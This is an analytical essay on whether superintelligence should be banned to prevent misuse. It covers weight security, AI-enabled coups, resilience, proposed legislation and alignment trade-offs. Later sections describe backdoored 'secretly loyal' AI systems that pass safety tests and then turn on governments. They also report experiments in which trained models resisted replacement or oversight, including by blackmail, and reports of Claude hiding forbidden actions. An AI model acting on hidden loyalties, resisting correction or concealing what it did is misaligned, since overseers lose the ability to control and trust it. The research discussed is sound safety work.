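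Controlling chips does little good if a terrorist can steal a finished model, so companies would also have to protect their model weights, the trained parameters that determine what an AI can do. Hendrycks and colleagues want security that would stop a well-funded terrorist group or an employee who believes all models should be free, but they do not expect it to stop a superpower. A serious attempt to do that could take years and would drive out many foreign researchers, including the Chinese citizens who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues are more worried about public release, which nobody can reverse, and propose an international agreement not to release the weights of any AI that matches an expert virologist.

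Some users will try to misuse even a well-guarded model through its public service. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend using several imperfect safeguards at once to stop them, including training the AI to refuse, filtering questions and answers, and checking customers' identities. A virologist with a real need could get access that would be denied to an anonymous new account. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would be presumed partly liable if their AI helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction.

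These measures seem well suited to stopping a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which would have to get past all of them, but they become much less effective over time. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, when tracking the most advanced chips would no longer be enough. Capable open-weight models could make the barriers useless sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues call nonproliferation temporary, and want governments to use the time it gives them to protect infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

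#### Competitiveness

The last part of the strategy is mostly about a state's own weaknesses. Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and Hendrycks and colleagues report that many analysts see at least a 10 percent chance that China will invade it within a decade. An invasion would hurt Western AI much more than Chinese AI, so they want Western governments to subsidize chip factories at home. They also recommend securing the supply of drones, making immigration easier for AI scientists, and requiring AI agents to take reasonable care not to harm the public.

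This does little directly to prevent misuse. It is meant to let a country forgo a monopoly without becoming helpless. However, a government that builds up its drones, hacking tools and AI chips also builds much of what a would-be dictator within it would need.

### The encryption findings of December 2026

The discovery of serious flaws in encryption is an early test of whether a few AI companies can keep dangerous knowledge to themselves. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone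 develop new attacks.

Anthropic had been more open about earlier results. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company also published a theoretical attack on some of the newer encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers, and that independent cryptographers called the attack impractical. The findings Anthropic has kept back concern cryptography that people already rely on. This is a sensible basis for deciding what to withhold, though outsiders have to trust the companies to apply it correctly.

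The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award in 2012, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will remain inside one country or "a handful of AI laboratories" (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She has a stake in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the companies' own experience supports her. Two competing laboratories found weaknesses separately within months of each other. They may not have found the same ones, but a third laboratory could presumably find some too.

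Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser with approval, and her view is compatible with theirs because they need to keep the secret only until people have moved to the newer encryption standards, which do not have the same weaknesses. Both companies had planned to move their own systems several years from now and have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. If a rival takes two years to rediscover the flaws, most of the damage may be avoidable, but if it takes six months, many slower organizations will still be exposed. Every rival can now tell from the public warning that there is something to find.

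A superintelligence would be harder to copy than a mathematical insight, since it would probably need a great many chips as well as knowledge. In that respect, nonproliferation would be easier than the encryption case suggests. It could be harder in another respect, because defenders already have a replacement for the broken encryption. If an AI discovered a simple way to make a lethal virus, there might be nothing to switch to, and the secret would have to be kept much longer.

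The episode also raised the question of who supervises the few. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, attributes this to people who spoke to the New York Times. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA then denied that it was slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs*. Nobody has shown that the agency or the companies misused the findings, but the public could not easily tell if they had.

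### When the few are the danger

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to take over the government in Moscow. Elite troops refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Coups have so far needed the cooperation of thousands of people, and some have failed because enough of those people refused.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how AI could remove this obstacle. They argue that once AI is more capable than humans across the board, a very small group, or even one person, could stage a coup, even in an established democracy. They describe three ways AI would make a coup easier.

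A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal only to him, and he might not have to say that he was doing so. Any government, especially one with powerful rivals, would be attracted to machines that fight better than soldiers and work faster than clerks, and each replacement could look reasonable by itself. But if the machines follow even his illegal orders, there may be nobody left who could refuse such an order by the time he gives one.

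The head of an AI company starts with less military power, but he could build AI systems that are secretly loyal to him. They would behave normally and pass every safety test, and an army might buy them and put them in charge of its weapons. They would then turn on the government when he told them to. If AI systems were designing their successors by then, they could pass the loyalty on, and a few people who tampered with one generation might control all the later ones.

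Leaders could also exploit exclusive access to the best AI. If a company had an unreleased AI far better than anyone else's, its chief executive could put a huge number of copies to work on political strategy, propaganda, hacking and new weapons, without needing human staff who might object or talk to a journalist. The chief executive could use the results to gain influence gradually, until a coup became possible or unnecessary.

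Restricting access makes this last danger worse. Every measure that keeps a powerful AI from terrorists also keeps it from legislators, courts, journalists and the political opposition. *Superintelligence Strategy* offers some protection against a government misusing AI at home. Its rules would require AI agents to avoid serious harm to the public, and it recommends light regulation over nationalizing the industry. But its threats of sabotage are aimed at foreign projects. A president who used AI only to entrench himself at home might never give a rival power enough reason to attack.

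Amodei shares much of this fear, even though he wants democracies to lead. Among those who might misuse AI to seize power, he worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He runs one of these companies and finds it awkward to list them, but includes them because they have the computers, the expertise and daily contact with enormous numbers of users. He also worries that a drone army could leave too few "fingers on the button", since it could fight without soldiers who might refuse.

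His answer is to let democracies use AI for defence, except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic enemies. He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against their own citizens, and would be very cautious about fully autonomous weapons. He wants AI companies to promise publicly not to stockpile military hardware or let one person use large amounts of compute without accountability. These are good rules, but a leader planning a coup has already decided to break more important ones and may well ignore these too.

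Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want safeguards that are harder for one person to remove. AI systems should refuse to help anyone carry out a coup, including the head of the company that built them. Independent experts should audit the systems for secret loyalties, and companies need security strong enough to stop their own senior staff from tampering with the systems. Governments should buy AI for critical uses from several suppliers, so that no single firm could use hidden loyalties to control the whole army. Developers should also share their most powerful capabilities with several groups that can check one another, such as different branches of government, instead of leaving them to a few executives or officials.

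Sharing of this kind is compatible with nonproliferation, since a legislature's investigators could have access to a superintelligence without anyone posting it on the internet. But each new group with access adds people who could leak, sell or abuse it. Secrecy about the technical details of a weapon is probably justified, but there is much less reason to let the holders hide how capable the AI is, who can use it and what orders it will follow, because that secrecy mostly protects the holders themselves.

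The safeguards would also have to be in place before anyone held a superintelligence, because the holder might be able to block them afterwards. Existing safeguards are mostly voluntary. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Such controls could catch a rogue employee, but they would be much less useful against a chief executive who dominated his board or a president who had decided to ignore the accord.

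## The view that it should be built and misuse met with defences

People can distrust any small group that holds superintelligence and still oppose a ban on it. Some want it shared widely, so that anyone who abuses it faces others who are equally well equipped. Some care less about who has it than about defences such as vaccines, backup power and secure software. Others want the law to punish harmful uses of AI rather than restrict its capabilities. One person can hold all of these positions, but supporters of restrictions have a different reply to each. Most opponents of a ban also expect great benefits from superintelligence, and Bostrom has tried to weigh those benefits against the risk.

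### Putting it in many hands

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, issued a "Statement on Superintelligence". It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. More than 30,000 people signed.

*The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), a hostile reply published soon afterwards in the technology magazine Mindplex, argues that a ban in the West would only move the research elsewhere. China would speed up, North Korea or Iran might work in secret, and criminals might build their own versions from leaked code. The countries that obeyed the ban would have nothing comparable to defend themselves with. The essay adapts an old argument against gun control, that a ban leaves the weapons to outlaws.

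This is a serious objection to a ban that binds only some countries, but a weaker one to a ban that China also accepts. The part about criminals is doubtful, because a gang could not easily hide the enormous data centres now needed to train a leading model, and it could steal a superintelligence only if somebody else had built one.

Mindplex also predicts that no petition will stop the work, since investors and armies want it too much. An open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month pause, and the companies carried on. But in September 2026 Amodei, who in January had thought a slowdown unrealistic, called on the leading companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly added their names. Goertzel (2026) recounts in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that the White House pushed back and Beijing denounced the idea. The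 prediction may therefore still prove right.

Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who founded SingularityNET, a project to decentralize AI. He rejects the idea that the world is safe once AGI is in "the right hands". He thinks evil happens to people, companies and nations when competition for limited resources pushes them into grandiosity or excessive self-protection, and he admits that it has happened to him. If he is right, choosing a virtuous holder is a poor safeguard, because the holder may not stay virtuous. That is a reason against a monopoly, but not clearly a reason for having many holders, since each could go wrong in the same way.

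A ban might produce the monopoly its supporters fear. The Statement would let development resume once scientists agreed it was safe, and somebody would have to do the research that persuaded them. The policy analyst Dean Ball concluded that this would require an officially approved institution, probably under a group of governments, which already have armies and police. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". His objection does not apply to a permanent ban, or to safety research that stops short of building superintelligence.

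Supporters of wide distribution argue that people who hold superintelligence can check one another. A general with the only superintelligence might disarm everyone else, but if he were one of a thousand holders, he would face 999 systems about as capable as his own, whose owners would all have a reason to stop him. A newspaper could use its system to expose forged evidence, and an opposition party could search government software for hidden loyalties. Officials would also not have to decide in advance whom to trust.

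Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a more cautious proposal in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Some inventions favour attackers and others favour defenders, and he wanted people to deliberately speed up the defensive ones. He called this "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defence, decentralization or democracy. His examples include cleaner indoor air, better vaccines and more secure software. Good ventilation removes an engineered virus as readily as a natural one, and it works without anyone identifying the attacker or watching the population. If enough defences were like this, people could share powerful technology without a guardian to supervise them.

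Defensive acceleration therefore tries to create the conditions under which wide distribution would be safe. It may also need a period of limited distribution. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) endorse Buterin's idea in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* and suggest that the most advanced models could find and fix software flaws before weaker, widely available models could exploit them. That works only while the defenders have better AI than the public does.

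People who want restrictions can reply that sharing superintelligence protects much better against would-be rulers than against would-be killers, because a killer needs only one weakness that nobody has fixed. If one person in a million would release a plague, a hundred people with superintelligence would very probably include no such person, but a billion would include about a thousand.

Even if everyone had access to the same superintelligence, those with more computers would have more power. A government that ran ten million copies would have a large advantage over a citizen who ran one. Wide access would keep strong holders in check only if computers were also spread widely, or if many weaker holders could combine quickly against a strong one.

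Even the Mindplex essay, which favours wide distribution, relies on a guardian, a benevolent superintelligence that would watch for rogue AIs, neutralize them and enforce global standards. A system able to do that would be more powerful than all the others, so whoever directed it would have the monopoly that wide distribution was supposed to prevent. The plan would avoid this only if the guardian were value-aligned and refused to serve its makers' ambitions.

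### Preparing society for attacks

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI and want it to become central. They regard making AI models well behaved as only one defence among many, and want protections that still work when a dangerous person has a highly capable model. They made this argument while announcing a new research organization devoted partly to resilience, so they have a stake in the argument.

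Whether resilience is still neglected depends on whether one measures the money pledged or the protection in place. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", according to Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American power, water and similar essential services are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against its risks.

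#### The time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* makes the best-developed argument for preparing for misuse. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that AI could help terrorists hack essential services or make new biological weapons, that some will try, and that a single attack could kill millions. But she denies that the answer is to indefinitely prevent such AI from spreading.

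Her reason is that the cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, while the cost of matching any *given* level of ability falls quickly. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling at this rate, a capability that first cost *C* would cost *C*/10^(*t*/2) after *t* years. A billion-dollar model would cost a million dollars to match after six years and $10,000 after ten.

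Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had shrunk in the same way. At first, inspectors could have watched a few large enrichment plants. Eventually they would have had to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would have become more intrusive and less effective every year.

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could teach power companies about the coming threats and build the best models into security software. They could also defend against disease by screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing drugs that work on many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment and improving monitoring for outbreaks. Toner is not an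 expert in either field and offers these only as examples of the effort required.

Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of dangerous capabilities. They can also detect these capabilities earlier, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps people with weapons work. This brings Toner closer to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang than her title suggests, since they too treat nonproliferation as a way to gain time. She differs mainly in emphasis, as she would put most of the effort into the defences.

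#### An attack on a power grid

Bernardi and colleagues describe how society could adapt to an AI capability once people have it. They divide a disaster into the harmful use, the first harm that results, and the wider damage that follows. Society can make the use less likely (avoidance), stop it from succeeding (defence) or limit the damage afterwards (remedy).

Suppose a terrorist group uses AI to find flaws in the computers that run a regional power grid. Hackers working for a state have done something similar without AI, cutting the power in Ukrainian cities.

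*Avoidance* can work by threatening punishment or by making an attack harder to carry out. States could agree to track down and prosecute cyberterrorists wherever they operate. Against a group that expects to die, it would be more useful to detect intruders while they are still exploring the network and lock them out.

*Defence* means preparing for the group to attack anyway. The grid's operators could use their own AI to find and patch the flaws first, and companies could warn each other as soon as one of them notices an intrusion. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) compares defensive AI to an immune system. The AI learns what normal activity looks like, flags anything unusual and can begin to contain it before a human notices.

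*Remedy* begins when the power fails. Hospitals switch to backup generators, and engineers who have practised restarting the grid bring it back section by section. A compensation scheme spreads the cost so that no single region bears all of it.

Imperfect measures can prevent much of the harm when combined. Suppose 100 groups plan attacks of this kind. If avoidance stops half of them and defence defeats nine in ten of the rest, five succeed. If preparation reduces the damage from each by 80 percent, the five together do as much harm as one successful attack on an unprepared country. The numbers are invented, and a flaw common to every grid would make the failures happen together, but this multiplying effect is why people favour resilience over relying on a single barrier.

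#### When there is no recovery

The calculation looks much worse if each successful attack releases a disease that can kill billions. If no treatment works, remedy contributes almost nothing, and avoidance and defence have to stop every attempt. Stopping 95 attacks out of 100 would be an excellent result for a power company, but five successful releases of such a disease would end civilization.

Recovery from a tyranny could be just as difficult. Bernardi and colleagues suggest rerunning an election if there is strong evidence that someone manipulated it, and point out that Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have rerun elections. But those countries still had institutions that could order a new vote. A ruler whose superintelligence controlled the army would have no reason to allow one.

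Advocates of defence sometimes compare AI security with problems that society already manages. *You Can't Export Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, predicts that AI security will resemble cybersecurity or fraud prevention more than traditional nonproliferation. Banks survive a steady amount of fraud because no single fraud ruins everyone. The comparison fits attacks on the power grid much better than the release of an engineered plague, since a single release could harm people everywhere.

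Society also learns slowly, and often only after people have died. Bernardi and colleagues use road deaths and smoking as examples of successful adaptation, but action on smoking came decades after its dangers were widely understood. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot, which might itself be the catastrophe.

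The buffer could also be very short. Meta's Llama model leaked online one week after the company made it available to researchers on request. A similar leak of a superintelligence would leave almost no time to prepare. Toner concedes that if AI advances very fast and several new threats arrive together, "I don't particularly like our chances". Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, doubts that even the developers are ready. He cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team assessing whether its models were too dangerous, shortly after saying it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in one of them.

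Resilience can still be a good idea despite all this, and supporters of a ban can want it too. Toner's argument concerns capabilities that already exist and are getting cheaper. She doesn't extend it to limits on the most advanced systems, and she thinks chip export controls could realistically reduce the number of countries and companies able to build those systems. Someone could therefore accept everything she writes about terrorists and still want to forbid superintelligence. Delaying its creation would give defenders more time than any delay in its release.

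### Regulating what people do with it

A limit on what AI can do also limits its good uses. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a model whose developers have removed its knowledge of virology, which might make it less helpful to a terrorist, but also to a student or a scientist trying to cure a disease. A law against making biological weapons doesn't restrict the student's use of the model.

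Governments can restrict dangerous uses of AI before a disaster happens, just as they require trials before a company can sell a new drug. Bernardi and colleagues suggest limiting automated decisions in some high-stakes jobs until the AI has proved trustworthy, and requiring human oversight of others. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2023 would have barred AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons. Rules like these could protect against outsiders and also make it harder for a leader to stage a coup, unless the leader had already escaped them.

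The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar announced in September 2026, takes the opposite approach. It defines the banned technology by its abilities. The ban covers any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. It also covers any AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Much of what it bans falls well short of an AI that *far surpasses* the best humans at essentially everything.

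Criticism began the same day. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, found much to like in the proposal but thought it went too far. He could accept a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, and had asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023. He objected that the ban would be permanent and that the United States would impose it alone. A week later, Townhall's *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) called for regulation and security instead of a ban. Not all of these critics would regulate only how AI is used, since Marcus's position would leave room for strict limits on development.

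*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in November in the libertarian magazine Reason, makes the most detailed objection, which is that the bill would punish people for what a system *could* do, whether or not it has harmed anyone. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying an AI with even one of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as traits that could lead to superintelligence. One is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors said in their press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their account the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. The article also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

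The scale of the intervention is another worry. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* accepts that AI poses risks of misuse but points out that controlling nuclear weapons has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It argues that more extraordinary measures need stronger justification.

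Supporters of restrictions can answer that the law already forbids people to possess some things, because punishment after their use would come too late. A private citizen may not build a nuclear bomb, even if they promise never to detonate it. Sanders and Casar make this comparison when they describe their maximum sentence of 20 years as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. If a superintelligence could help one person kill billions or take over a country, a law that punished only those acts would not deter someone who expected to die or to control the courts.

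That reply justifies forbidding a capability before anyone has misused it, but it does not justify a vague definition. A law against nuclear weapons can name the materials and devices it covers. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence might cover a great deal of ordinary AI research, and developers could not easily tell when their work became a crime. Congress could meet much of Reason's objection by writing a narrower definition, while still acting before anyone misuses a superintelligence.

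## Would a superintelligence obey a destructive holder?

The misuse argument assumes that a superintelligence would carry out a destructive order. Suppose a defence minister tells one to design a disease that will wipe out a rebel province. It might design the disease, refuse, or agree but use the laboratories and money he offers for some purpose of its own. If every superintelligence would refuse such orders, misuse would be no reason to ban the technology. If nobody could control one, loss of control might still justify a ban, but the minister's character would matter much less.

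### The alignment dilemma

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a dilemma in which work that protects humanity from a takeover by a superintelligence may expose humanity to misuse. If engineers fail to align the superintelligence, it may seize power in pursuit of goals they did not intend. If they succeed, it pursues the goals of particular people, who can turn it against everyone else, as Friederich and Yum had each argued.

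In the second horn of the dilemma, the system gives outsiders' aims no independent weight, so how bad the outcome is for outsiders depends on how much the group it serves cares about them. Even a superintelligence that served only five directors would treat the public well for as long as those directors cared about the public.

If the people controlling a superintelligence stopped being kind, the outcome would depend on whether its alignment was static or dynamic. An AI is statically aligned with a group if its goals match the group's current goals, regardless of what the group later wants. It is dynamically aligned if its goals keep matching as the group's goals change, perhaps because its underlying goal is to do whatever the group wants at the time. Suppose a president sincerely supports a free press when she takes charge of a superintelligence, but five years later wants to jail her critics.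 A dynamically aligned system would help her jail them, while a statically aligned one would still protect the press, and she would have to overcome its resistance.

Static alignment therefore gives some protection against holders whom power corrupts. It also makes elaborate misuse harder, because a plan with many steps fails if the system's goals and the holder's diverge partway through. The drawback is that mistakes are hard to correct. If the engineers got the original goals slightly wrong, or if people later changed their minds for good reasons, the superintelligence would keep pursuing goals they didn't want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that static alignment could quickly turn into misalignment in this way.

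It is unclear whether current methods produce dynamic or static alignment. Training a model to follow instructions looks dynamic, since the model's behaviour changes with its instructions. Training it on a fixed set of human judgements about good and bad answers looks more static. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave the question to future experiments.

Alignment also comes in degrees. With luck, a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but too unreliable for anyone to use in a coup. But partial alignment could also do little to stop the system from seizing power, while still letting someone misuse it once. Even a single misuse could be disastrous if the order was to release a disease.

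### Users and designers

A customer who wants a model to do something harmful has to persuade or trick it. Developers train their models to resist this. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reviewed these efforts and found that no company had managed to prevent misuse, and they saw no compelling reason to expect that anyone would. Some people who try to misuse models work for governments and have plenty of skill and money.

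The people who build a model can retrain it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite studies in which a tiny amount of further training overwrote the good behaviour a developer had instilled. Anyone with a copy of the trained parameters can do this, so a thief, or someone who downloads an open-weight model, has much the same power as a designer. A government could also threaten the designers until they retrained the model for it. GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, refused some harmful requests even from its own designers, but only because they had chosen to train it that way.

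The techniques for making a model behave well can serve almost any purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In a variant called constitutional AI, another AI gives most of the feedback, guided by a written list of principles. Anthropic, which developed the method, acknowledged in 2022 that it would also make it easier to train "pernicious systems". Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by inserting patterns into its internal activity that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Someone with access to that activity can use the same technique to make the model less honest.

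Training a model to be helpful and truthful also makes it more useful to a poisoner. Developers try to offset this by also training it to avoid harm, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a model not trained to be helpful would be much less dangerous in the poisoner's hands.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment methods probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but they allow for exceptions. Research on robustness, for example, tries to keep a system's behaviour stable when it meets unfamiliar or hostile inputs, which makes the system harder to misdirect without giving anyone finer control over it. Many social measures also avoid the trade-off, since a slower race between companies or an independent audit should make both AI takeover and misuse less likely. They don't want researchers to give up on alignment, because a method that greatly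 reduced the chance of a takeover might be worth using even if it made misuse somewhat more likely.

Their argument also shows why refusal is difficult to engineer. A superintelligence that wanted to avoid misuse could probably foresee and defeat most attempts, including attempts to retrain it. But many safety researchers want AI to be *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it, because the first version will probably contain mistakes. A fully corrigible superintelligence would let a tyrant retrain it too, while one that could resist a tyrant could also resist an honest engineer. Everyone would then be relying on it to tell the two apart.

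### Virtuous and subordinate models

Experiments on current models have found signs of this tension. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained language models on three constitutions. The "virtuous" constitution draws on Aristotle's ethics and encourages honesty, justice, self-respect and the pursuit of excellence. The "subordinate" one draws on his account of the natural slave and instructs the model to obey human authority and accept the function people give it. The third is a generic list of principles for a helpful and harmless assistant.

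The researchers used a form of constitutional AI for the training. A model might receive the question "How do I steal my grandfather's wallet?" and begin to explain. A second model, guided by one of the constitutions, criticized and rewrote the answer, and the researchers trained the first model on the rewrite. They did this with a small model, Mistral-7B, and repeated the main tests with two larger ones.

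They tested the resulting models for two kinds of danger. For ordinary harm, they used a standard set of requests for help with things like weapons, cybercrime and harassment, and put the models in realistic working situations that tempted them to misbehave. For what they call existential risk, they measured attitudes and actions that would be dangerous in a far more powerful system. They asked the small models whether they would endorse 779 statements, such as that the best way to achieve one's goals is to gain as much power as possible. In 240 further scenarios, a model working as an office assistant read in its inbox about a plan by the organization, such as to replace it or to start checking its actions. The researchers recorded whether the model fought the decision.

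The virtuous models were the most inclined to seek power and resist control, and the subordinate ones the least. But the virtuous models refused ordinary harmful requests more reliably than the subordinate ones. The same pattern appeared when the researchers further trained a model that already had the generic safety training. Training it to be more virtuous made it more independent without making it noticeably more harmful, while training it to be more subordinate made it more submissive and more willing to help with harmful requests.

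Del Pinal and colleagues infer that a very capable virtuous AI would probably refuse to help someone build biological weapons and start a war, and that a subordinate one would be more likely to agree if the right authority asked. They have not yet tested this directly. Their subordinate models deferred to humans in general, so they could obey a stranger who made a harmful request, but a dictator's superintelligence might defer only to him. The experiment is therefore better evidence about misuse by users than about misuse by rulers.

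The paper's title is also more alarming than its measurements. In the office scenarios, a model could raise its score by threatening blackmail, but also by arguing against the decision or asking the organization to reconsider. Polite objection is much milder than a takeover, and it is roughly what people would want from an AI given a monstrous order. Supporters of refusal should worry instead that the researchers made a safe model less safe just by training it further on a different constitution. A holder with access to a superintelligence's parameters could try the same thing.

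### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, described it as a constitution of sorts. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if it can complete it only by working around the rules.

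This is a sensible defence against loss of control, but it helps against a destructive holder only if the rules also bind the people in charge. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the draft prohibits certain actions outright, so it does not require blind obedience. A system could follow both parts of such a code by refusing to design the minister's disease and then letting him switch it off. This is attractive because the system would never have to overpower anybody. But the minister would then have it retrained and switched on again. Somebody other than the machine would have to stop him, such as a court, a regulator or engineers who refused to do the work.

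Microsoft plans to revise the draft code and use it to guide models from 2027. It has not yet used the draft in training, so nobody knows how well models trained on it would refuse harmful orders. Del Pinal and colleagues' results suggest that emphasizing deference could weaken a model's refusals, and Microsoft could check for this before it adopts the final version.

### How far trained character carries over

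Even a holder who wanted a virtuous superintelligence might fail to get one. Developers can train a model only on situations they think of, and a superintelligence would face many that nobody had imagined. Its good character would have to carry over from training to those new situations.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports encouraging results from experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas reduced the model's own misbehaviour to about zero on a test made up of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about the principles Claude is supposed to follow also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test raised the test score but did not improve behaviour in separate audits. Models seem to generalize better when they learn the reasons for good behaviour than when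 they just practise the right answers.

AI can also do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to train away ten known faults, including deception and a willingness to help users get around safeguards. The agents' best methods still worked on a test the agents had not trained for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also did better than those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each.

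These successes are real, but researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults, and a superintelligence would differ from the models in the study by much more than a factor of 4.7. The methods also needed little computing, with each attempt training the model for about half an hour on a single chip. If an AI can find a way to remove a fault with so little computing, it can presumably find a similar way to add one, which would help a holder who wanted a model to stop refusing orders.

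Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. His account is consistent with that of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that some kinds of training carry over much better than others, but it suggests that the better methods have not solved the problem.

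It is hard to know how today's models would behave with more power. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thought most current language models were pretty well aligned. He would find it a close call between what Claude 3 Opus and a typical human would each want after ideal reflection, and would probably pick Claude. He was still very worried about future systems.

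One reason to worry is that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would refuse a destructive holder when it had the power to do what he asked. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) is concerned with situations in which an AI really could get away with going rogue. A developer can test an AI only where failure would be survivable, and has to hope that it will behave the same way where failure would not be. Tests of refusal have the same limit. Even if a model refused a fictional dictator a thousand times, that would not show for certain that it would refuse a real one when it could give him control of a country.

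### Taking power instead of granting it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubts that anybody would get the chance to misuse a superintelligence. MIRI argues in *The Problem* (2024) that if researchers build one with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. It would very likely have goals, and very likely the wrong ones. It might also be far more capable than its makers. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and in 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to beating any human within three days. On this view, the minister's superintelligence would obey him only while that served its own goals.

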